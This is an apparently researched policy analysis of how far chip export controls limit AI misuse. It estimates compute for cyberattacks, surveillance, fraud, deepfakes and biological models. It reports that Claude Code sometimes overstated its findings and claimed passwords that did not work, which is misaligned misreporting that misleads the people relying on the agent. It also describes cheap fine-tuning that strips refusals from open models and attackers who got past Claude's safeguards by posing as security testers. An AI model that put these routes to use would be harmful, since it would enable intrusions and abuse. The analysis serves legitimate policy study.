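The leading training run in the earlier example would occupy 145,000 H100s for 100 days. A criminal gang or terrorist group could not assemble that many, so the plausible actors are governments and companies that a government protects. They would also need chips for experiments before the final run. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to such experiments, and other developers show the same pattern. A newcomer that divided its compute the same way would need more than twice the compute of the final run in total, though it could skip some experiments by copying published methods.

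The run would be hard to hide without a state's protection. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, so a regulator with access to those five companies could inspect most of the places where the run could happen. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that rival governments can probably see each other's AI projects, partly because the projects need many thousands of chips, but warn that this could change.

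Denying access to chips would stop a private group but only slow a state. With 14,500 chips instead of 145,000, the training run would take 1,000 days, and other developers would have built better models long before it finished. The model could still be dangerous, because the existence of better models would not reduce its abilities. A state could also avoid the delay by stealing a finished model's weights.

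### What 750 chips can do in a year

The US remote-access rule treats anything above its threshold of 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s, as "significant volumes" of compute, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for a year, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each, gets:

750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about one-fiftieth of the leading training run. It is also far less than leading developers use. Epoch AI's median estimates of capacity at five US developers in December 2025 run from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. H100-equivalents are the number of H100s that would match a mixed collection of chips. OpenAI could do in less than four hours what 750 chips do in a year.

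| Training job | FLOP | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the former US biological threshold | 10²³ | 4 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 to 5 months |
| Model at the EU AI Act threshold | 10²⁵ | 1 year and 3 weeks |
| Leading training run (assumed) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

DeepSeek-V3 is the base for the Chinese model that alarmed technology investors in January 2025. The FLOP figure comes from applying the training rule to the 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens in DeepSeek's technical report. A company just below the US threshold could therefore train a model of that size without a licence, and could fine-tune or run far larger models that others had trained. Without a licence, it could not rent enough computing power from one data centre to train a leading model in a useful time.

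The threshold is less firm than it looks when given as a single number, because an H100 calculates about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but its TPP is the same either way. A developer who managed to train mostly in 8 bits could exceed the EU threshold in a little over six months without renting any more chips.

TPP also doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 has practically the same TPP as the H100 (15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*), but it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A company could therefore run more copies of a model, or larger models, on 750 H200s than on 750 H100s and still be below the threshold.

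A company may also be able to stay below the rule's threshold by splitting the work between sites. The rule adds together only linked data centres, which the law firm Katten describes in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) as those that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Training one model across several sites would presumably link them. But agents can work separately, so on this reading a company might rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres and have 7,000 for running agents.

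### Cyberattacks with many agents

A state intelligence service or a large criminal group might want to attack thousands of organisations at once. Figures published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) help to estimate how much compute this would take. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can take control of them without human help. The hardest so far is Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens to break into it, at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

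OpenAI has not said how large the model is. If it has 300 billion active parameters, processing 73.1 million tokens takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 30 hours on one H100. This estimate is probably too high for a model of this size, because an agent rereads much of the same text at each step and the system can reuse some of the earlier calculations.

A limit on chips is very unlikely to stop a single attack that needs 30 chip-hours. Running 10,000 such attacks at once, and finishing them all in 15.4 hours, would take about 20,000 H100s. The earlier estimate of 750 chips for 10,000 agents counted only the text that the agents write, and the true figure is probably between 750 and 20,000. If the higher estimate is right, 750 chips could sustain about 380 attacks at a time, or 590 a day.

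Denying attackers chips therefore reduces the volume of attacks and can also give defenders time. Early victims warn others and software companies repair the flaws that the attackers used, so if an operation needs a month instead of a day to reach all its targets, many of the later ones will be better defended. But this protection disappears if the attackers can buy the same work from a company that hosts the model. At $168 each, 10,000 attacks would cost about $1.7 million.

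### How success changes with compute

More compute can also make each attack likelier to succeed. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported on tests that AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular. Recent models had much larger token budgets than usual for self-contained hacking problems. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

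success with budget B = success with budget A + k × log₂(B ÷ A)

Here *k* is the gain in success rate from one doubling of the token budget. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so *k* is about 5.4 percentage points.

The effect of a chip shortage on an attacker then depends on the number of potential targets. If the attacker wants one particular network and has enough compute for 50 million tokens, halving that budget lowers the chance of success from 30 to about 25 per cent, and cutting it to a tenth lowers the chance to about 12 per cent. An attacker who will take any victim can instead use fewer tokens on each attempt and make more attempts. AISI and Irregular found that the number of tokens needed per success first falls and then rises as the budget for each attempt grows, so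 such an attacker would choose the budget that minimises this number and make as many attempts as the chips allow. Halving the number of chips would then roughly halve the number of victims.

Larger budgets also let models complete longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they do as well on tasks that take 14 hours. Tasks that take a person a week need billions of tokens. One billion tokens would occupy an H100 for about 17 days if the model had 300 billion active parameters, so dozens of chips could make a real difference to a long campaign against a single target.

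How much an agent benefits from extra compute depends on whether it can check its own work, for example by testing that a program runs correctly. On a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A chip shortage would therefore probably do less to limit dangerous advice that nobody can test quickly.

AISI's tests on complete networks include The Last Ones, a simulated attack in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* adds that the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, as it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

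| Simulated network | Model | Budget or median cost per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 100 million tokens | 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Up to 100 million tokens | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Up to 100 million tokens | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
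| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Up to 100 million tokens | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | Failed every attempt |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | $429 and 42.6 hours | Finished every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 and 15.4 hours | Finished every completed run |

A better model can improve results more than a larger budget can. Mythos Preview's success rate doubled between versions under the same limit, and GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as GPT-6 Astra for about 60 per cent less. A government that wants to keep these abilities from a hostile state would therefore gain more by restricting the chips used to train such models than the chips used to run them, provided that state cannot get their weights.

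The tests were easier than attacks on most large organisations. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models had their cyber safeguards switched off. The network had automated protection, but nobody was watching it and responding. Help Net Security reports that a router fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, AISI did not test what a skilled human attacker could do with the models' help.

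### Watching a population

Only a government, or a company working for one, is likely to have access to most of a country's messages and cameras. The compute it would need depends mainly on whether it analyses text or video.

Suppose a country has 50 million people who each produce 2,000 words a day in messages and transcribed phone calls, or about 133 billion tokens in total. Reading all of them with a 30-billion-parameter model would take 8 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, which requires about 230 H100s. A country of 1.4 billion people would need about 6,500. A government could use fewer chips if it used a smaller model, or searched for keywords first and had the model read only the messages that contained them. So a chip restriction might limit how thoroughly a large state reads its citizens' messages, but it would not prevent a smaller state from reading nearly everything.

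Analysing video takes far more chips. If a million cameras each supply one picture a second, and the model turns each picture into 250 tokens, the same model needs about 37,500 H100s. Officials could then ask open questions about what people are doing. If they only want to find particular faces, a specialised program might need 10 billion FLOP per picture, and 25 H100s could handle all the cameras. Denying chips to this government would therefore restrict its general analysis of video, but it could still track known opponents, and being tracked may be the greater danger to them.

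Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China, US officials are likely to refuse applications connected with military, intelligence or surveillance programmes, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). But chips sold for ordinary commercial purposes could be used for the same surveillance analysis, and 230 chips would be a small part of a large company's order.

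### Military AI

Military advantage was the stated reason for the US chip controls on China from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the chips restricted by the 2022 and 2023 rules as "critical for military advantage". But military AI systems have very different computing needs.

Denying a developer advanced chips would hardly slow work on a program that recognises vehicles in drone footage, because such a program can be small. If it needs 10 billion FLOP to examine a picture, training takes about three times as much each time it is shown one. Showing it 100 million pictures ten times each takes 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than a day on one H100. Collecting and labelling the pictures would be much harder than finding the compute, and the finished program could run on a modest processor in the drone.

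A military that wants a leading general-purpose model for planning operations, writing software or searching for flaws in an enemy's networks needs as much computing power as any other developer, so denying it chips can cause real delay. Denial can also reduce the number of simulations that engineers run or the amount of intelligence that a model can process each day. But a government can give its armed forces first claim on the country's chips, in which case most of the shortage falls on companies and universities. Chip controls may therefore affect the country's AI industry much more than its weapons.

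### The evidence from China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a large-scale test of denying access to chips, although they test the effect on the growth of a country's AI industry rather than on any particular misuse.

China has much less AI compute than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch's figures, which include smuggled chips, imply that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. These totals are rough, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that a chip's speed in FLOP does not fully describe its usefulness.

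Even so, 2 million H100s could in principle carry out 13 leading training runs at once. But China's chips are divided among many developers, and not all of the chips work well together. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an earlier analysis, found that domestic chips tended to have many defects, which made large training runs harder but not impossible. The state could reduce the division among developers by pooling chips for a project it considered urgent.

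Chinese factories have not filled the gap. Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of China's AI compute before the controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's best-known AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

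Chinese developers have also complained of a compute shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. In its 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company attributed the model's narrower general knowledge partly to having used less compute for training. Developers have a motive to blame a foreign government for their weaknesses, but the admission in the report is fairly specific and appears in a paper otherwise meant to show the model's strengths.

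The gap in ability is smaller than the gap in compute. On cyber tasks, AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Even a few months still matter, because AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months behind can reliably complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the leading models can.

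### Did the controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that the controls rest on an outdated belief that chips are a permanent chokepoint. The paper accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but contends that developers have adapted to the shortage. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model at a much lower price than those of its US competitors. The paper attributes this to managing memory better and using synthetic data (text that AI models generate for training), and calls this adaptation a rational market response to the controls.

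DeepSeek made important savings but still relied on advanced chips. By its own account, it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China under the 2022 rules. The H800 calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower links to other chips, and the US banned its sale to China in 2023. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes DeepSeek's hardware in general as a mix of chips bought before the bans, sanctioned imports and smuggled chips. CSIS concludes that controls "can delay but not decisively block" Chinese development. DeepSeek's success fits that conclusion better than it fits the claim that chips no longer matter.

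It is also uncertain how much of the efficiency the controls caused. A chip shortage gives engineers a strong reason to use less compute, but US developers with plenty of chips want to use less too, because cheaper models let them serve more customers. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so its competitors can use them. If everyone adopts a method that halves the compute a model needs, a country with seven times as many chips as its rival can still do seven times as much.

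Preserving that ratio may be enough for a government worried about military or commercial rivalry. Preventing misuse is harder, because an attacker's model usually only has to be good enough to do the harm. A method that halves the compute needed to reach that level doubles the number of dangerous models a given stock of chips can produce, even if the US lead stays the same.

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, and the available comparisons are poor substitutes. China's small share of world compute is weaker evidence that the controls work than it seems, because all the countries other than the US and China together have about 18 per cent, although most of them faced much lighter restrictions or none. American companies would probably have had a large lead anyway, because they had more money to spend. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies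 earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A shortage of chips may partly explain this gap, but the Chinese companies' lower revenue would also have led them to buy fewer chips without the controls.

Comparing China before and after 2022 has a similar problem. Demand for AI chips rose enormously around the same time, the US tightened and relaxed its rules more than once, and China increased its support for domestic chipmakers partly in response. The narrowing lag does not prove that the controls failed either, since it might have closed completely without them. Without the controls, China would very probably have had more compute, because it relied heavily on Nvidia and its companies kept buying many chips despite the restrictions. These figures are not enough to determine how many months that extra compute would have taken off the lag.

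## Dangerous uses that older, consumer and rented hardware can run

Even if sales of new AI chips were banned, an attacker could still use chips already in circulation, gaming cards from any computer shop, and machines and models rented from companies. The harm an attacker could do with these depends mainly on how good a model they can run.

### What fits on one gaming card

In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025), Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind. It used Nvidia's top gaming card, which was first the RTX 4090 with 24 gigabytes of memory and later the RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes, which cost under $2,500. With weights stored at 4 bits and some memory set aside for a conversation of 8,000 tokens, the older card can hold a model of about 28 billion parameters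 and the newer one about 40 billion. Epoch AI drew a trend line through the best scores of each group and measured the gap between the lines in months.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
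| LMArena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. The longest lag is on the only measure based on people's preferences. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer than the benchmarks suggest, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models* supports this warning with data on open models in general. They were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

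Long answers also take up memory. A model that reasons for 20,000 tokens before answering needs about 15 gigabytes for the conversation alone. By Epoch AI's formula, that reduces the largest model the newer card can run from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. But Epoch AI counted only models that fit entirely on the card. A user willing to wait longer for answers can run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory.

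The comparison ends with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, included no update to it by late November 2026. The best newer evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, which tests models and publishes the index in the table. Its *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had matched GPT-5 at its medium setting by April, eight months after GPT-5 came out.

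In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 52 on the index, one point below GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4, a leading model 3.4 months older. A model that fits on a gaming card therefore came close to the frontier of March 2026 about five or six months later. This is a rough estimate from two editions of one index, but it gives no sign that the lag has grown.

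Models with equal overall scores can have different strengths. On a test of factual knowledge that deducts marks for wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10, a kind of gap that Artificial Analysis attributes largely to model size. On tests of working through tasks with software tools, the smaller model led 55 to 46. A home model is therefore less useful than the lag in overall scores implies for someone who needs one obscure fact and cannot check it, but it may be more useful than the lag implies for someone who wants an agent to try things on a computer.

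Small models also reach their scores slowly. Qwen3.8 27B wrote 128 million tokens to complete a newer and harder version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. A gaming card writing 70 tokens per second would need three weeks for that. (The model scores only 20 on the newer version, but scores from different versions are not comparable.)

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". That seems about right for general ability, but it is less certain for a particular dangerous skill, which may depend on knowledge that small models lack or that their developers have left out.

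### A trillion parameters on a server from 2020

The strongest open models are too large for a gaming card, but they can run on older data-centre chips. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. At 4 bits each, the weights take about 500 gigabytes, and their scaling factors add about 5 per cent, for a total of about 525 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, has up to 80 gigabytes of memory. A standard server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has 640 gigabytes, which leaves about 115 for conversations once the model is loaded. Moonshot's own files also fit, though they take nearly 600 gigabytes because the company stores some weights more precisely.

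| Open-weight model | Parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 14 GB | One gaming card |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 395 GB | One server with eight A100s |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | 525 GB | One server with eight A100s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 890 GB | Two such servers |

The old server is also fast enough to be useful. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, eight A100s do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Each token of Kimi K2.5 takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the server can generate at most about 15,600 tokens per second, enough for about 300 agents writing 50 tokens per second each. Agents read much more than they write, and the chips spend time exchanging results, so a few dozen agents is a safer guess.

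AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are only months behind the leading models at hacking, and an attacker could run either one on one or two six-year-old servers with Nvidia A100 chips. US export rules cover the A100, whose total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992 is just over the main threshold of 4,800, but Nvidia had already been selling the chip for two years when the rules took effect.

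Engineers are also finding ways to run large models with less GPU memory. Large mixture-of-experts (MoE) models divide their weights into blocks called "experts" and use only some of them for each token. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026) describes a system that serves 16 requests at once on Nvidia L4s, which are modest data-centre cards, while keeping some of the experts outside the cards' memory. The method is meant for organisations that want to run models without sending private data to an outside company, but it would also help an attacker who is short of memory.

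Models keep improving on hardware that stays the same. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open models that run on one laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory and reports a 4.7-fold gain on the Artificial Analysis index in 24 months. An index score is not a quantity of intelligence, so the 4.7 figure means little by itself, but the improvement matters for chip controls because a computer bought in 2024 could run much more capable models by 2026 without any new hardware.

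### Sexual-abuse imagery and deepfakes

Image models are much smaller than leading language models. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image model of 2022, has about a billion parameters, which take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A mid-range gaming card can run it and make a picture in seconds. Some open video models released in 2025 need about 8 gigabytes of memory and make a five-second clip in a few minutes.

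Even training Stable Diffusion took relatively little compute. Its developers reported using 150,000 hours of A100 time, which 256 chips can supply in 24 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is about 7 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the threshold US officials once set for biological models and about one seven-thousandth of the compute used in the leading training run in the earlier example.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse material online, warned in October 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and make as many images as they liked offline, with no chance of detection. In 2025 it found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024, and classed about two-thirds of them in the most severe legal category. The count includes only videos its analysts found and doesn't show which hardware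 made them. But no plausible chip control would have prevented them, because the models are already public and can run on a graphics card bought for games.

The same applies to fake sexual images of adults. Laws against making, possessing and sharing the material can still limit this harm, and so can the platforms where people post it. Publishers of image models can also keep abuse material and sexual content out of the training data, though this affects only future models.

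### Fraud and impersonation

A fraudster needs convincing text or a convincing voice, and both take little compute to produce. Suppose a gang wants a million personalised messages of 200 words each, or about 267 million tokens. The 30-billion-parameter model in the earlier example writes 67 tokens per second on a gaming card, so it would take 46 days to write the messages one after another. But the card can write several messages at once, because one reading of the model's weights can serve them all. Writing ten at once might cut the job to five days.

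Tests on people suggest that scam messages written by AI work well enough to be worth sending. In September 2025 Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, sent scam emails written by well-known commercial chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card can easily write persuasive emails too.

Copying a voice takes even less computing power. Open voice models with under a billion parameters can imitate a speaker from a short recording. In June 2025 somebody used an AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as US secretary of state Marco Rubio and contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable obtained by the *Washington Post*. Nobody has said publicly which program the impostor used, but one gaming graphics card would have been enough to generate the voice.

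A lack of computing power rarely limits fraud. Fraudsters also need phone numbers, working email accounts, and bank accounts that can receive the money and pass it on before anyone freezes it. A bank disrupts a fraud more by delaying a suspicious transfer for a day than a government does by withholding an H100.

### Cyberattack with small open models

Hackers have already used a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight model from 2024, to generate commands to run on a victim's machine. The team linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. Google's security researchers later called this the first case they had seen of malware querying a language model in a live operation. The hackers reached the model through a public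 hosting service, though they could have run it on their own hardware.

A month later the security company ESET found a program that used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to carry out the steps of a ransomware attack. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, whose team reported that a complete attack took about 23,000 tokens. The model has 3.6 billion active parameters, so processing those tokens takes less than half a second of computation on an H100.

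These cases show that small models can be used in an attack, but they give little evidence of how much the attacker gains. In the Ukrainian case, a competent hacker could have written the commands into the program beforehand. Newer small models can do more. Google's Gemma 4 31B completed 36 per cent of a hard set of command-line tasks, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5 at its low setting, according to Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that in October 2026 a laptop running Qwen3.8 27B completed a set of agent tasks in 18.7 minutes.

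Larger open models are more worrying. In an October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, researchers gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes for Firefox that were visible in its public code but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. If all of that money went to renting H100s at an assumed $2.50 an hour, it would buy 400 chip-hours, or about two days on eight chips.

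A shortage of chips still limits how many organisations an attacker can target at once, but it hardly hinders the search for one exploitable flaw in a widely used program.

### The price of removing safeguards

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that this often takes "minimal compute". In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did it to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a single chip for under $200. The 75-minute fine-tuning job in the earlier example would cost about $3 at $2.50 an hour, or perhaps $20 with a few failed attempts. Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 would take about the same number of FLOP, because it has 32 billion active parameters, but it would require the eight-chip server's memory.

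Developers can make this harder by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts useful for biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such texts. They resisted much better than models protected by earlier methods, but by the training rule, fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes only 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than nine hours on one H100. An attacker's main obstacle would be collecting and understanding the texts, and a limit on chips would make that almost no harder.

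Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker only what the model can already do. Before releasing its open models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It still fell short of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had not rated as highly dangerous in either field. This was good evidence about that release, but open models have improved a great deal since, so someone would have to repeat the test for each important new one.

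*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) calls the benefits and dangers of open weights inseparable. Countries that could never afford to train a large model can download one, adapt it and run a small version on conventional servers. Because this requires no special hardware, criminals can do it too.

### Biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of language. Scientists use them to predict what a sequence does or to propose new sequences. These models are much smaller than leading language models, so they fall below thresholds designed for language models.

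| Biological model | Training FLOP | Time on 750 H100s | Time on eight A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 (2024) | 1.3 × 10²² | 12 hours | 5 months |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 41 days | 34 years |
| Evo 2 (2025) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 86 days | 71 years |

The compute figures for Evo 1 and Evo 2, which were developed by the Arc Institute in California and its partners, come from applying the training rule to the models' published sizes. The figure for ESM3 comes from its developer. All three are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The former US threshold for biological models, 10²³ FLOP, would have covered ESM3 and Evo 2 but not Evo 1, which a group willing to wait could train on the old server.

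In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using fine-tuned Evo models with 7 billion parameters, including Evo 1, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses in the laboratory. These viruses are harmless to people, and the experiment depended on skilled biologists. But a model of that size takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the computing part of the work could run on a gaming graphics card.

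Controls on chips could in principle delay the training of a model like Evo 2, which took more than 2,000 H100s. Such a delay is less useful when the weights are public, and the Arc Institute published Evo 2's, which fit on a single A100 at 16 bits. As a safeguard, the team left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data. EvolutionaryScale instead limited access to its model, ESM3, by releasing only the smallest version for download.

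In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, assessed 57 biological AI tools. They put 13 in their highest category of concern, and eight of those were fully open.

Even before the current models existed, modest hardware was enough to generate designs for toxic molecules. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reported a test of whether their software could be used for harm. It proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours on the company's own server. The researchers made none of them, and turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take much more work. Trials have now produced some evidence on the separate question of whether AI help gets an untrained person through the laboratory work.

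### Renting the machine

Someone without the right hardware can rent it by the hour. At an assumed $1.50 per chip per hour, the eight A100s that hold Kimi K2.5 cost $12 an hour, or $288 a day. The owner of the machines knows who is paying and how heavily the chips are used, but normally cannot see what the customer runs on them.

Ball quotes US officials warning in 2023 that China might use rented machines to get around the chip rules. The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses this only for very large customers. One old server has a TPP of about 40,000, and the supplier needs a licence when a customer's total reaches 12 million, so a Chinese company could rent about 300 of these servers from one data centre before the supplier needed a licence.

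At that limit, older chips can run more copies of a large model than new ones. An A100 has the same 80 gigabytes of memory as an H100 but less than a third of its TPP. The limit therefore allows 2,400 A100s, which hold 300 copies of Kimi K2.5, or 750 H100s, which hold 93. Each copy runs more slowly on the older chips, but an operation that needs many agents working at a moderate pace can run more of them within the limit by renting old hardware.

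Customers can also pay a company by the token to use an open model that it hosts, without renting or owning hardware themselves. About ten companies offer Qwen3.8 27B, and its price in late November 2026 was $3 per million tokens of output, according to Artificial Analysis. At that price, the million scam messages would cost about $800. A company that hosts an open model can screen requests, as the developer of a closed model does, but a customer it turns away can try the other hosts and, if they all refuse, run the model on the gaming card.

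### Using somebody else's model

An attacker who uses a commercial model through an ordinary account runs the attack on chips that the model's developer lawfully owns, so rules on who may buy chips do not apply. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-documented case.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used the agent to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers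 got past the safeguards partly by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences. Over the ten days after it noticed the activity, Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and worked with the authorities.

Most of this account comes from Anthropic alone, which has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear. Several security researchers complained that it published too little technical detail for others to check its claims. Anthropic did report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, which weakens the report's headline claim.

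By then, the United States had been restricting chip sales to China for almost three years and Anthropic did not offer its services there, but the group needed only working accounts. Even running ten agents against each of the 30 targets at once would have taken between 23 and 600 H100s by the earlier estimates, all in someone else's data centre. The new remote-access rule would not have caught this, because the amount is below the threshold and the users had hidden their identities.

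Chip controls may have helped indirectly. Anthropic could catch the group only because the requests passed through its systems, and a group with an equally good model of its own would have had no reason to risk using an American company's. If a shortage of chips keeps a state's own models behind, its hackers have a reason to take that risk. However, nobody outside the group knows why it chose Claude, and any such benefit shrinks as open models improve.

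Ordinary criminals also use hosted models. In August 2025 Anthropic described one who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Others steal access to the models. In early 2025 Microsoft took legal action against a network that had used customers' stolen credentials to get into its AI services and then resold the access. The buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

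A host with poor safeguards can also be the main source of a harm. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Users had discovered that Grok would undress people in ordinary photographs. After a public outcry, xAI restricted the feature. It could do so in a few days because every request went through its own computers, whereas nobody can withdraw a feature from image models that people have already downloaded.

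### Can small actors be ignored?

Supporters of chip controls can answer most of this with Aarne and Petrie's point that small amounts of unregistered computing power matter little to people who lack the weights of powerful models. Aarne and Petrie add that whoever has the most computing power will have the best models and can use them to build defences against what everyone else can do. On this view, it is enough for controls to cover the frontier.

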